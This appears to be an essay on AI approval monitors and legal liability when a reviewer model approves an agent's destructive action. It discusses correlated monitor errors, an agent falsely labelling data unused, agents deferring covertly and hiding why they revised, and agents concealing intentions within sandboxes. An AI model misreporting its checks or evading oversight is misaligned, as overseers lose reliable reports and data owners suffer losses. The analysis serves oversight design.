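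A challenge from the partner in charge significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 settings. A colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven. The client's chief financial officer, who had an interest in the answer, had much less influence. When the officer pushed for a figure closer to the client's own, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved toward it. Hinting at a promotion or a job made the agents less willing to revise, and many called the hint a threat to their independence.

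The agents therefore resisted people with an obvious interest and gave way to those who seemed to have none. This is worrying in an approver, because a proposing agent can easily look like a disinterested colleague. Under pressure, the GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards the more cautious estimate, while most of the others moved in either direction. If an approver behaved like the GPT-6 models and Opus, pressure would mainly make it refuse more often.

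Wang also found that agents that changed their estimate usually justified the new one using the case materials and seldom mentioned the person who had objected. An investigator who read only the final justification would see what looked like independent reasoning. Wang warns that two AI systems reviewing each other could agree out of deference, and that the record would show only the agreement. The experiment did not test this, because every challenge came from a character in a human job. The cases also had no correct answer, so Wang could measure how far the agents' estimates moved but not whether they became less accurate.

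### Why two similar models are not two checks

Suppose a company uses two approvers, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests, and an action runs only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same request 1% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If their mistakes have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each approver. With r = 0 this gives the 1% above. With r = 1 the two approvers always fail together, and the second adds nothing.

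Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models judged which of two answers was better, and each was right more than 90% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With that correlation, the formula gives the chance that two approvers both miss a harmful request as 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 50 harmful ones, a single approver with a 10% miss rate lets five through. Adding an independent second approver would cut that to an average of 0.5, while adding one with correlated errors would cut it only to about three.

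If the agent proposing an action mistakes a storage volume in use for an unused one, an approver running on a similar model is more likely to make the same mistake than one running on an independent model.

A weaker approver can be the better second check. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which were right about 66% of the time. If the second approver misses 34% of harmful requests but has this low correlation with the first, about 4.4% get past both, compared with 6% for two strong but similar models. But such a weak approver would probably also reject a large share of sound requests.

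Adding more models has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), converts k judges with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges. With the measured correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy.

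Buying from different vendors does not solve this. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's study each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family made the panel slightly less independent. More accurate models may not solve it either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to share more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

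When a company uses several AI approvers, the strength of the check also depends on how it combines their verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a lone correct objection. Letting any one approver block an action would preserve that objection but cause many more false alarms.

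These correlations come from questions with known answers, so the 0.56 in the calculation stands in for a figure that a deployer should measure on its own requests. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found a similar pattern in a task closer to approval. AI monitors checking payments tended to fail together when they relied on the same evidence, and Zanolini recommends counting independent sources instead of votes.

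Using a separate session for the review helps reduce one bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports, from tests of ten leading models, that a model often rates an action more favourably when it has just produced that action. The bias was much smaller or absent when the action came from another model or a person. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude had produced. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors and did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer and not from the difference between the models.

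### A test of independence

An investigator can judge whether an AI approver was a real check by looking at the information it had, its pattern of mistakes and its power to refuse. The approver needs to pass all three tests, and it may pass them for one action and fail for another.

The investigator should ask whether the approver had any relevant fact that did not come from the proposer. If Vendor A's agent wrote the summary that called the volume unused, Vendor B's reviewer had no separate source for that claim, which was the only one that mattered. More text from the agent would not have helped. Claude Code's classifier did better when it had more context about the systems it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic says this was the main change behind a fall in its miss rate from 12% to 7% on a set of simulated attacks. A log showing when someone last used the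 volume would have given Vendor B's reviewer the same kind of context.

The pattern of mistakes is harder to judge from a single incident, but a deployer can measure it in advance. The most useful figure is the approver's miss rate on the harmful actions that this agent proposes, which may be much higher than its miss rate on a vendor's general test set. The deployer should also ask which underlying models the two products use, because Vendor A and Vendor B may both use the same one. An approver that misses most dangerous commands adds little protection, even if its mistakes are completely independent of the agent's.

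An approver has the power to refuse only if its refusal stops the action and stands until someone supplies a new fact. Claude Code's last check on a subagent lacks this power because it can only attach a warning. An approver also can't refuse actions that never reach it. OpenAI cautions that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

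In the running example, Vendor B's reviewer was able to refuse requests, and it may well have had a good record on others. But if it had only the agent's claim that the volume was unused, it could not have discovered the mistake, however capable it was. The customer would then want to know who decided to show the reviewer nothing else.

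## Whether approval relieves the party behind the proposal

When the customer asks Vendor A to pay, Vendor A can argue that even if its agent was wrong to call the volume unused, Vendor B's reviewer approved the deletion, which could not have run otherwise. Courts have heard versions of this defence for decades in cases about people. When a personnel officer fired an employee because of a supervisor's report, or a judge signed a warrant that a police officer should never have requested, the approval did not automatically protect the supervisor or the police officer. The defence is stronger in medicine, where a doctor's decision to prescribe can protect a drug maker from one kind of claim, mainly because the doctor knows things about the patient that the maker does not.

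If the customer sues Vendor A for negligence, it would have to show that Vendor A failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Vendor A might have been careless, for example, in selling an agent that labels volumes "unused" without checking whether anything uses them. Courts differ on whether deleted data count as damaged property, and many restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Unless the claim survives those limits, Vendor A doesn't need the defence that someone else approved the deletion.

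### Factual, proximate and superseding cause

A careless act is a factual cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without the carelessness. For Vendor A, the test is what would have happened if it had been careful, rather than if it had not been involved. If a careful agent would have checked the volume for activity, found some and never proposed the deletion, then Vendor A's carelessness was a factual cause of the loss. The approval was also a factual cause.

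Proximate cause is the main limit on liability for harms that a party's carelessness helps to cause. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, calls the term a misnomer, because the cause need not be the nearest one and the issue is whether the defendant should be held responsible. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US common law published by the American Law Institute, uses "scope of liability" instead. Under section 29, a defendant is liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. An agent should check a volume before calling it unused because someone may otherwise delete data that are in use, which is what happened to the customer. If a technician had tripped over a cable while rushing to restore the records, Vendor A's carelessness would be a factual cause of the fall, but the risk of falls is not why agents should check volumes.

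A superseding cause is a later, independent and unforeseeable cause that relieves the earlier actor of liability. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, explain the Restatement's approach with a train accident. The engineer carelessly fails to sound the horn before a crossing, and a careless driver pushes someone else's stopped car onto the tracks. Courts that looked for a single final cause would have blamed only the driver. Under section 34, the engineer is also liable if the horn would have prevented the death, and the jury divides the damages. A much stranger event can still end liability. If a manufacturing defect stalls a car on the tracks and an engineer with plenty of time to stop deliberately runs it down, the manufacturer does not have to pay for the death.

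An approver's ordinary mistake is much more like the careless driver's conduct than the murderous engineer's. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their approvers miss some harmful actions. A company that builds agents for customers who use these approvers can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a wrong approval.

An older rule fits approvals even more closely. A dissent in *Braun v. New Hope Township* quotes section 452 of the Restatement (Second), under which a third person's failure to prevent a harm threatened by the defendant's carelessness is not a superseding cause. Vendor B's reviewer would be the third person here, since it failed to prevent a deletion that Vendor A's agent carried out. The rule has an exception when the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the third person, through lapse of time or otherwise. The majority in *Braun* used this exception to relieve two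 defendants after a township improperly reinstalled a warning sign, which the dissent thought was a misapplication. Vendor A would argue that the company shifted the duty in the same way by installing a reviewer.

Whether that argument succeeds may depend on where the customer sues, because negligence in the United States is mostly state law. Iowa's highest court dropped the label "proximate cause" in 2009 and adopted the Restatement (Third) approach, as *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015) explains. Connecticut has abolished superseding cause where the later act was merely negligent. The rest of the doctrine, which covers unforeseeable intentional wrongs, crimes and forces of nature, was at issue in a 2019 case before the Connecticut Supreme Court. In Texas, the judges in *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors* (2006) split over whether a later cause was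 superseding, under a list of factors that one of them called "broad and rather amorphous".

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the Restatement (Third) goes too far, because courts have special rules limiting the liability of someone who only makes another person's wrong possible. On their reading of the 2005 draft, a person who cosigned a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable when the friend hit someone, although an Illinois court had refused to recognize a similar claim. This objection is strongest when someone other than the defendant inflicts the injury. It does little to help Vendor A, whose own agent issued the command that destroyed the records.

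English courts similarly hold a defendant liable, usually, only for loss that would not have happened but for its conduct, and an intervening act can break the chain of causation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, applied these principles to AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The law firm Freshfields reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the taskforce compared criminal misuse of AI to a stabbing, for which the knife's maker is not generally liable because the criminal made an independent decision. But when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, the taskforce considered its developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An AI reviewer's approval is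 itself the act of an autonomous system, so it seems unlikely to break the chain. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, as Legal IT Insider notes in *AI liability clarified*.

### A biased report and an unbiased decision

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which an approver had been misled in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, and her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, were hostile to Staub's military duties. In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning, which required him to report to her or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. Staub later said the rule he was accused of breaking did not exist.

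That April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left a voicemail. Buck, who had no hostility to the military, relied on the accusation, reviewed Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub filed a grievance alleging that Mulally had made up the basis for the warning, but Buck did not follow up with Mulally and stood by her decision.

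A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a federal law against discrimination based on military service. The Seventh Circuit appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied wholly on the two supervisors. She had also read Staub's file and spoken to one of his co-workers. The court admitted that her investigation "could have been more robust" but thought it was enough.

The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Scalia's opinion relied on general tort law. Buck's judgment was a proximate cause of the firing, but the supervisors' conduct could be one too, since injuries commonly have several. Her judgment was not a superseding cause, which must have an independent origin and be unforeseeable. Scalia also noted that if the hospital were right, an employer could isolate one personnel official from the supervisors, have that official read each employee's file before firing anyone, and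 so escape liability for whatever biased supervisors had put in the file. A company could do much the same with an AI reviewer that read only the agent's account of its own proposals.

The hospital argued more narrowly that it should at least escape liability if the decision-maker had independently investigated the employee's claim of bias and rejected it. The Court refused to adopt this "hard-and-fast rule" because an investigation can still depend on the biased report. If the investigation leads to a firing for reasons unrelated to the report, the employer is not liable, though under this statute the employer must prove that those were the reasons. But the report may still be a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the firing was entirely justified apart from it. An employer whose investigator relies on facts from the biased supervisor has in effect delegated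 fact-finding to that supervisor.

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that Staub should win but would have protected more employers. He read the statute as requiring that bias motivate whoever really made the decision. An official who rubber-stamps a recommendation, or who knows that a report may be biased and does not investigate, has handed the decision to the person who made the recommendation or report. But if the official investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to dispute the report, the employer should not be liable. Alito compared this official to a judge, who does not hand over part of the decision to a witness by believing the testimony. Scalia replied that a witness is not an actor in the events on trial, whereas Buck and the supervisors had all acted for the hospital.

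The two views could lead to different results when a reviewer does some checking. Suppose Vendor B's reviewer had confirmed that the volume existed and belonged to the company, and then accepted the agent's statement that it was unused. A court might call that a reasonable investigation under Alito's approach, but under the majority's it would matter that the most important fact still came from the agent.

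### A decision on independent evidence

Four years later, in *John Woods v. City of Berwyn* (2015), the Seventh Circuit held that an approval did break the chain of causation. Ronald Hamilton, a fire department lieutenant, reported that his colleague John Woods had talked about wanting to kill people at work. The fire chief, whom Woods accused of discriminating against him because of his age and a back injury, asked a city board to fire Woods. Three members of the board held a hearing at which Woods had a lawyer, called witnesses and cross-examined others. The board then fired him.

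The court assumed for the sake of argument that the chief was biased, but the city still won. A formal hearing would not have protected the city if the board had taken its facts from the chief. The board instead relied on Hamilton, who had been in the conversation and had no bias that anyone could show. The chief had not been there and did not testify about what Woods said. Woods denied making the threats, and the court did not decide whether he had. An approver who uses independent evidence can therefore break the causal chain even if the approval turns out to be wrong.

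Woods also argued that the board was a rubber stamp, because the chief could not recall it rejecting any proposed discipline in ten years. The court was not persuaded, since the board had received fewer than five recommendations in that time. The argument would have been stronger with evidence that the board had skipped full hearings or relied entirely on the charges. An AI reviewer's log would contain far more decisions, but a court following this reasoning would still care more about the grounds for the approvals than about their number.

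In an earlier Seventh Circuit case that the law firm Johnson & Bell describes, the employer was liable because the decision-maker had relied solely on a biased supervisor's memo. Vendor B's reviewer was in a similar position if Vendor A's agent wrote the summary and the reviewer checked nothing else, even if it could have. An investigator would therefore need to find out whether the reviewer ran any checks before approving the deletion.

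### A judge's signature

In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a judge's approval did not settle whether the officer who sought it was liable, even though a judge is about as independent an approver as the law provides. Malley, a Rhode Island state trooper, read a police summary of a wiretapped call, concluded that a couple named Briggs had possessed marijuana, and applied for warrants to arrest them. A state judge signed these and 20 others. Police arrested the couple at home, and newspapers reported it. A grand jury did not indict them, and they sued Malley.

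The trial judge ruled for Malley, mainly on the ground that the other judge's decision to issue the warrants had broken the causal chain. A comment in the *Arizona Law Review*, also called *Malley v. Briggs*, traces this reasoning to earlier Fifth Circuit decisions. The Supreme Court rejected the reasoning in a footnote, because tort law makes people responsible for the natural consequences of their actions, and an arrest is a natural consequence of asking for an arrest warrant.

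Most of the opinion is about qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages for reasonable mistakes. Malley argued that an officer who believes the facts in an application always acts reasonably by letting a judge decide. The Court held that such an officer loses immunity if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the application was inadequate. It reasoned that busy judges sometimes approve unreasonable requests, so the officer has to take care before asking and cannot escape blame "by pointing to the greater incompetence of the magistrate". The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Malley's request had been unreasonable.

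Even so, a judge's approval can help an officer in a borderline case. The Court said that an officer is not liable when the judge makes a mistake that a competent judge could make. Justice Powell, who dissented in part, wanted to give the judge's decision substantial weight as evidence. He wrote that police gather information and judges weigh it, and that an officer who fears being sued may stop bringing facts to a judge. That worry applies less to Vendor A, which gains nothing by avoiding review because it could face a claim if its agent deleted the volume without asking anyone.

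In 2012 the Court gave approvals more weight in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (FindLaw's copy). A man with gang ties had fired a sawed-off shotgun at his former girlfriend's car. Detective Curt Messerschmidt applied for a warrant to search the home of the man's former foster mother for all guns and for evidence of gang membership. A sergeant, a lieutenant and a deputy district attorney reviewed the application before a magistrate approved it. The residents sued, arguing that the police had grounds to search only for the shotgun.

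The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) held that Messerschmidt and the sergeant had immunity. It called the approvals "certainly pertinent", though not conclusive, to whether the officers could reasonably have believed the warrant was valid. The majority reasoned that one of the reviewers would have raised the error if it had been obvious. Justice Kagan objected that the police and the prosecutor were on the same team, and that the ruling would let teammates "confer immunity on each other". Justice Sotomayor pointed out that all 13 federal judges who had previously considered the case thought the search for gang material violated the Constitution.

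The majority's inference depends on the reviewers noticing different mistakes, but AI reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If their errors were as closely correlated as those that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured, four AI approvals would provide only about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. A court that counts an AI approval as evidence of care should therefore ask how likely the reviewer was to catch a mistake the proposer had made.

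### When a warning to the approver is enough

The learned intermediary rule is the best precedent for Vendor A. In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe it. A patient who suffers a side effect that the maker properly described to the doctor has no claim against the maker for failing to warn, but may still have a claim against the doctor.

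Under this rule, a maker that adequately warns the doctor has met its duty to warn. A superseding cause, by contrast, excuses a party that was careless. If the warning was inadequate, the maker can be liable even though the doctor chose to prescribe the drug, unless the doctor already knew of the risk or would have prescribed it anyway. The rule covers only warnings, so it does not protect the maker of a contaminated drug.

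It makes sense to let the maker, which knows what the drug does, rely on the doctor, who knows about the patient's other illnesses and medicines. The doctor also has the training to understand the warning, owes the patient a duty of care, and can decide against prescribing. Under section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) on products liability, the maker therefore has to warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that their doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk. Courts have also required direct warnings in some mass vaccination programmes, where no doctor weighed the risk for each person.

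Similar rules outside medicine may fit a dispute about software better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn the final users by adequately warning the buyer, as long as it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on.

An AI approval would work like a doctor's prescription only if the agent disclosed what it had not checked, and the reviewer understood why that mattered and could either get the missing fact or refuse the action. A person or company behind the reviewer would also have to owe a duty to whoever might be harmed, which they may not have accepted. Vendor A's agent should have disclosed that it had not checked the volume, but it called the volume unused. The reviewer could refuse the action but had no way to inspect the volume. This is like a drug maker telling a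 doctor that a drug is safe for a particular patient when neither has seen the patient's records.

### How far the precedents reach

*Staub* is an imperfect match because the supervisors wanted Staub fired, and the statute required that intent. Vendor A's agent was not trying to destroy the customer's records, and courts do not attribute legal intent to software, so the customer would have to rely on negligence, where foreseeability matters more. The Court relied on general tort law to treat Buck's decision as one cause among several, so that part of its reasoning is still useful.

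The parties in *Staub* also had a simpler relationship. Mulally, Korenchuk and Buck all worked for the hospital, so it did not matter to Staub which of them was most at fault. Vendor A and Vendor B are separate companies. The decision therefore gives more support to a claim against the deployer, which put both systems to work, than to one against Vendor A. (Whether a court can combine what one agent knew with what another did is a separate problem of agency law.)

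*Malley* involved a public official with qualified immunity, which neither Vendor A nor its agent has. To succeed against the trooper, the Briggses had to show that no reasonably competent officer would have applied for the warrant. The customer only has to show that Vendor A failed to take ordinary care, so an approval that would protect a police officer in a borderline case might not protect a software company. A court would also have to judge the conduct of the people who built and tested the agent, because software itself has no professional standard to meet.

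*Malley*'s practical argument applies to companies even without the immunity. If every approval relieved the party behind the proposal, Vendor A would do best with customers whose reviewers approved everything, and it would have less reason to make its agent check volumes. The approver would then receive worse proposals and approve some of them.

### Vendor A

In the running example, Vendor B's approval probably does not relieve Vendor A of legal responsibility. The reviewer's mistake was foreseeable, and it resulted from the agent's own statement that the volume was unused. Data loss is also the harm that makes it careless to label a volume unused without checking. The customer's claim against Vendor A would therefore be about as strong as if there had been no reviewer, although Vendor A may still use the approval as a bargaining point.

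Vendor A could try to show that the reviewer would have approved the deletion even without its agent's statement. An expert may be able to test this with software, though nobody could test it properly with Linda Buck. Suppose the expert reruns the saved request 100 times with "not checked" in place of "unused". If the reviewer refuses 80 times, the false label probably mattered. If it refuses only ten times, the label probably didn't affect the approval, and the customer would have to argue that a careful agent would never have proposed the deletion. The test works only if the same version of the reviewer is still available. Freshfields reports that the UK taskforce saw a related difficulty, since some AI systems are too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened.

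Vendor A's position would improve if the reviewer had used its own evidence. For example, the reviewer might have checked the company's usage log, which showed no activity because a fault had stopped it from recording. The approval would then resemble the board's decision in *Woods*. A simpler argument is that Vendor A's failure to check was not a factual cause of the loss if a careful agent would have consulted the same log and proposed the same deletion. The customer would do better to ask who was responsible for the log.

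A frank proposal would help Vendor A too. Suppose its agent had written that it had not checked whether anything used the volume, and the reviewer could have inspected the volume but approved the deletion without looking. Vendor A could then argue that it had adequately warned an approver who could act on the warning, or that the duty to prevent the loss had shifted. I would not treat either argument as a complete defence, because an agent that proposes irreversible deletions without checking may be badly designed even if it describes them honestly.

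Vendor A has a stronger argument that the approval was a superseding cause if a criminal took control of the reviewer and made it approve the deletion. The attack would still have to be unforeseeable, which is hard to argue if Vendor A knew that attackers often target such reviewers.

### The company that deployed both systems

The company has a weaker case than Vendor A for treating the approval as somebody else's decision, because it gave the loose instruction, put the agent to work on storage that held customers' records, and chose the reviewer. If it also limited the reviewer to a summary, it did roughly what Scalia feared employers would do, which was to give the final decision to someone who had to rely on the file.

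The approval may still help the company show that it took reasonable care. It could have run the agent with no check, and *Messerschmidt* supports treating a review as relevant evidence. The weight of that evidence depends on what the company knew about the reviewer. Tests showing that the reviewer caught nearly all harmful deletions by this agent would help a great deal, but a high approval rate would not.

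The reviewer can also count against the company. Installing a check on deletions shows that the company knew its agent might propose a bad one. If its staff also knew that the reviewer could not tell whether a volume was in use, the customer could argue that a reasonable company would have required a backup or a human check before letting the agent delete the volume.

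## What the party behind the approver takes on

Vendor B never promised the customer anything. Its contract is with the company, and the customer may not have known that a reviewer existed. US and English law do not generally require people to protect strangers from harm caused by someone else, so Vendor B would have owed the customer nothing if it had never offered to check deletions. Because it did offer, the customer can try two claims: that Vendor B checked carelessly, and that its reviewer is a defective product.

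### Section 324A

In many US states, a claim for careless checking would rely on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which a Kansas court quotes in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*. The section applies to anyone who undertakes, free or for payment, to provide a service to someone else that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third person or that person's things. If they do not take reasonable care, they are liable to the third person for the physical harm that results, as long as at least one of these is also true:

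- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had undertaken to perform a duty that the other party owed to the third person; or
- the harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on them.

Courts have applied this kind of rule to people who only inspected someone else's work. In 1964, the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable for injuries that followed when it carelessly performed a free service. The California Court of Appeal reviewed a trial judge's ruling that a safety consultant hired by an employer owed the workers nothing. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, such a consultant should realize that its services protect the workers, and it can be liable to them even if it has not fully taken over the employer's safety obligations. A reviewer that a company installs to stop its agent from destroying data has a similar job.

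The customer must first show that Vendor B undertook to provide that protection. Kansas courts look for an affirmative step by which the defendant assumed an obligation or meant to act for someone else's benefit. Vendor B has probably taken that step if it runs the reviewer on its own servers and advertises that the reviewer stops harmful deletions. A developer that only publishes code has done less. OpenAI, for example, has published the code for Auto-review. If a company adapted that code to run on another firm's model, OpenAI could argue that it never undertook to check that company's actions.

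The scope of the service matters too. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc.*, people who lived near a beryllium plant sued an engineering firm that had measured the plant's emissions in 1971 and 1982. The firm found that they exceeded federal limits and told the owners but not the neighbours or the government. The trial court ruled for the firm. Vendor B did more than measure and report, because its reviewer decided whether the deletion could run.

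Section 324A also covers only physical harm. If a court treats the deleted records as a purely financial loss, the customer will need a different legal basis for its claim.

### Who relied on the reviewer

Increased risk is hard to prove because courts usually compare a careless check with no check at all. Without a reviewer, the agent would have deleted the volume anyway. A reviewer that misses a bad deletion therefore leaves the risk unchanged unless its presence changed what somebody else did.

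The customer could also argue that Vendor B took over part of the company's duty to look after the records. The main evidence would be the contract between Vendor B and the company. Some US courts accept this argument only when the checker has replaced the other party's precautions, so Vendor B would try to show that the company was supposed to keep its own precautions in place.

Reliance is usually the better argument, because companies buy approvers so their staff can stop reviewing each action. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the finished work in the morning. A vendor that advertises such uses should expect its customers to stop checking individual actions.

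Under section 324A, the party that relied on the check can be either the person harmed or the party the check was done for. The Georgia Supreme Court adopted the section in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), after the state's lower courts had disagreed about whether an employer's reliance on its insurer was enough. The company's reliance on Vendor B would therefore be enough, even if the customer had never heard of the reviewer.

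That reliance must also have caused the loss, and here the weakness of human approval helps Vendor B. Suppose the reviewer replaced an employee who, like Anthropic's testers, would have refused only about 14% of dangerous requests. That employee would have had only a one-in-seven chance of saving the records, and a claimant normally has to show that the loss would more likely than not have been avoided. The claim is much stronger if the company gave up something that would have worked, such as an automatic backup or a seven-day delay before deletion. The customer's lawyers should look for a message in which someone at the company decided that the reviewer made the backup unnecessary.

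### The breast-implant certifier

European courts have dealt with a similar claim against TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Under EU law, a manufacturer could sell breast implants only after an outside body had approved its quality system, and the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV to do this. PIP secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone. It became insolvent in 2010, when the authorities discovered the fraud, so thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV.

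Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that certifiers are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

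German and French courts reached opposite results. In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain that one route open to Schmitt under German law required her to show that TÜV had broken a rule designed to protect people like her. The EU judgment established that the rules had that purpose. Germany's highest civil court still rejected her claim in June 2017, because her evidence did not show that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation. French law has no test about the rule's purpose, so French courts could concentrate on whether TÜV had been at fault.

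They also had much better evidence. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, relied on purchase records that TÜV's auditors had checked. The records showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not falsified the figures for the approved gel.

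TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production would have been complicated, and that it had no reason to try without some sign of trouble. The court treated the mismatch between the two as a sign of trouble that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The court also upheld the finding that TÜV's French sister company, a subcontractor on the audits, was at fault.

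TÜV did not have to answer for every certificate, though. The lower court had blamed it for certification from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the Cour de cassation sent that part of the case back. In a companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), the court rejected a starting date of September 2006 as too late, because the purchase records had shown the problem earlier.

An AI reviewer would be in much the same position as TÜV if it received a request that listed a volume as unused but included a log entry showing that an application had written to that volume an hour earlier. The vendor could not excuse the approval by saying that its reviewer had no duty to investigate, because the request itself contained the contradiction.

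### The ship surveyor

By contrast, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to recognize a duty in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), even assuming the checker had been careless.

In February 1986 cracks appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, which was carrying lead and zinc from South America. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a classification society that sets standards for ships and inspects them, recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have meant unloading the cargo. The shipowners objected, and after some temporary repairs he let the ship sail. It sank a week later with cargo worth more than $6 million. The cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowners, because the law capped a shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage. They sued NKK for the rest.

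Four of the five judges ruled for NKK. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, was willing to assume that the surveyor and the cargo owners had a close enough relationship for a duty to exist, but thought imposing one would not be fair, just and reasonable. Shipowners and cargo owners had bought insurance on the basis of international rules that divided the risk between them. A claim against NKK would disrupt that division, and shipowners would pay for it through higher fees. It also mattered to him that NKK was a non-profit organization promoting safety at sea and that the cargo owners had not known about the survey.

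Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought that the surveyor's control over the voyage mattered more. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but the owners would never have sailed without his approval. A repairer who fails to secure an inspection cover properly is liable if seawater ruins the cargo. Lord Lloyd could not see why a surveyor should escape liability if he carelessly tells the repairer that four bolts are enough when the cover needs six. He would have limited the surveyor's duty to emergencies with cargo on board, leaving out routine surveys.

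These courts disagreed partly because they decided different issues. The German court found no breach on Schmitt's evidence, the French court found a breach based on the purchase records, and the House of Lords did not assess the surveyor's conduct because it found no duty. The claimants' alternatives also differed. Cargo owners could insure against the shortfall, while the manufacturer in the women's case was bankrupt and the certifier's role under EU law was to protect them.

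Vendor B would cite *Marc Rich* in an English court, especially if the contract between the customer and the company capped the customer's damages at, say, $50,000. Vendor B could then argue that the customer was trying to get around a cap it had accepted. The customer would reply that Vendor B sells reviews for profit, that no international scheme shares out losses from deleted data, and that the reviewer controlled whether the deletion ran, since the software required its approval. These differences are substantial, but the customer would have to persuade the court that they justify a different result.

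The surveyor's change of mind has a parallel in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint, as reported in eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, alleges that OpenAI deactivated a user's account in August 2025 because of an automated safety flag, and that a human reviewer then restored it. The plaintiff says she later reported the user for abuse. If a court accepts those allegations, the flag would help her show that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger.

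### The reviewer as a product

A product claim would not require the customer to prove an undertaking. European law treats software as a product, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its status in the United States as unsettled. Claimants therefore often use several legal theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, combines claims for defective design and failure to warn with one for negligent undertaking.

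One wrong approval would not prove that the reviewer was defective. US law recognizes three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design; design defects; and inadequate warnings. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly, and that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That approach would help the customer if Vendor B had trained its reviewer on too few examples of storage deletions, because a maker is liable for manufacturing defects even if it took care.

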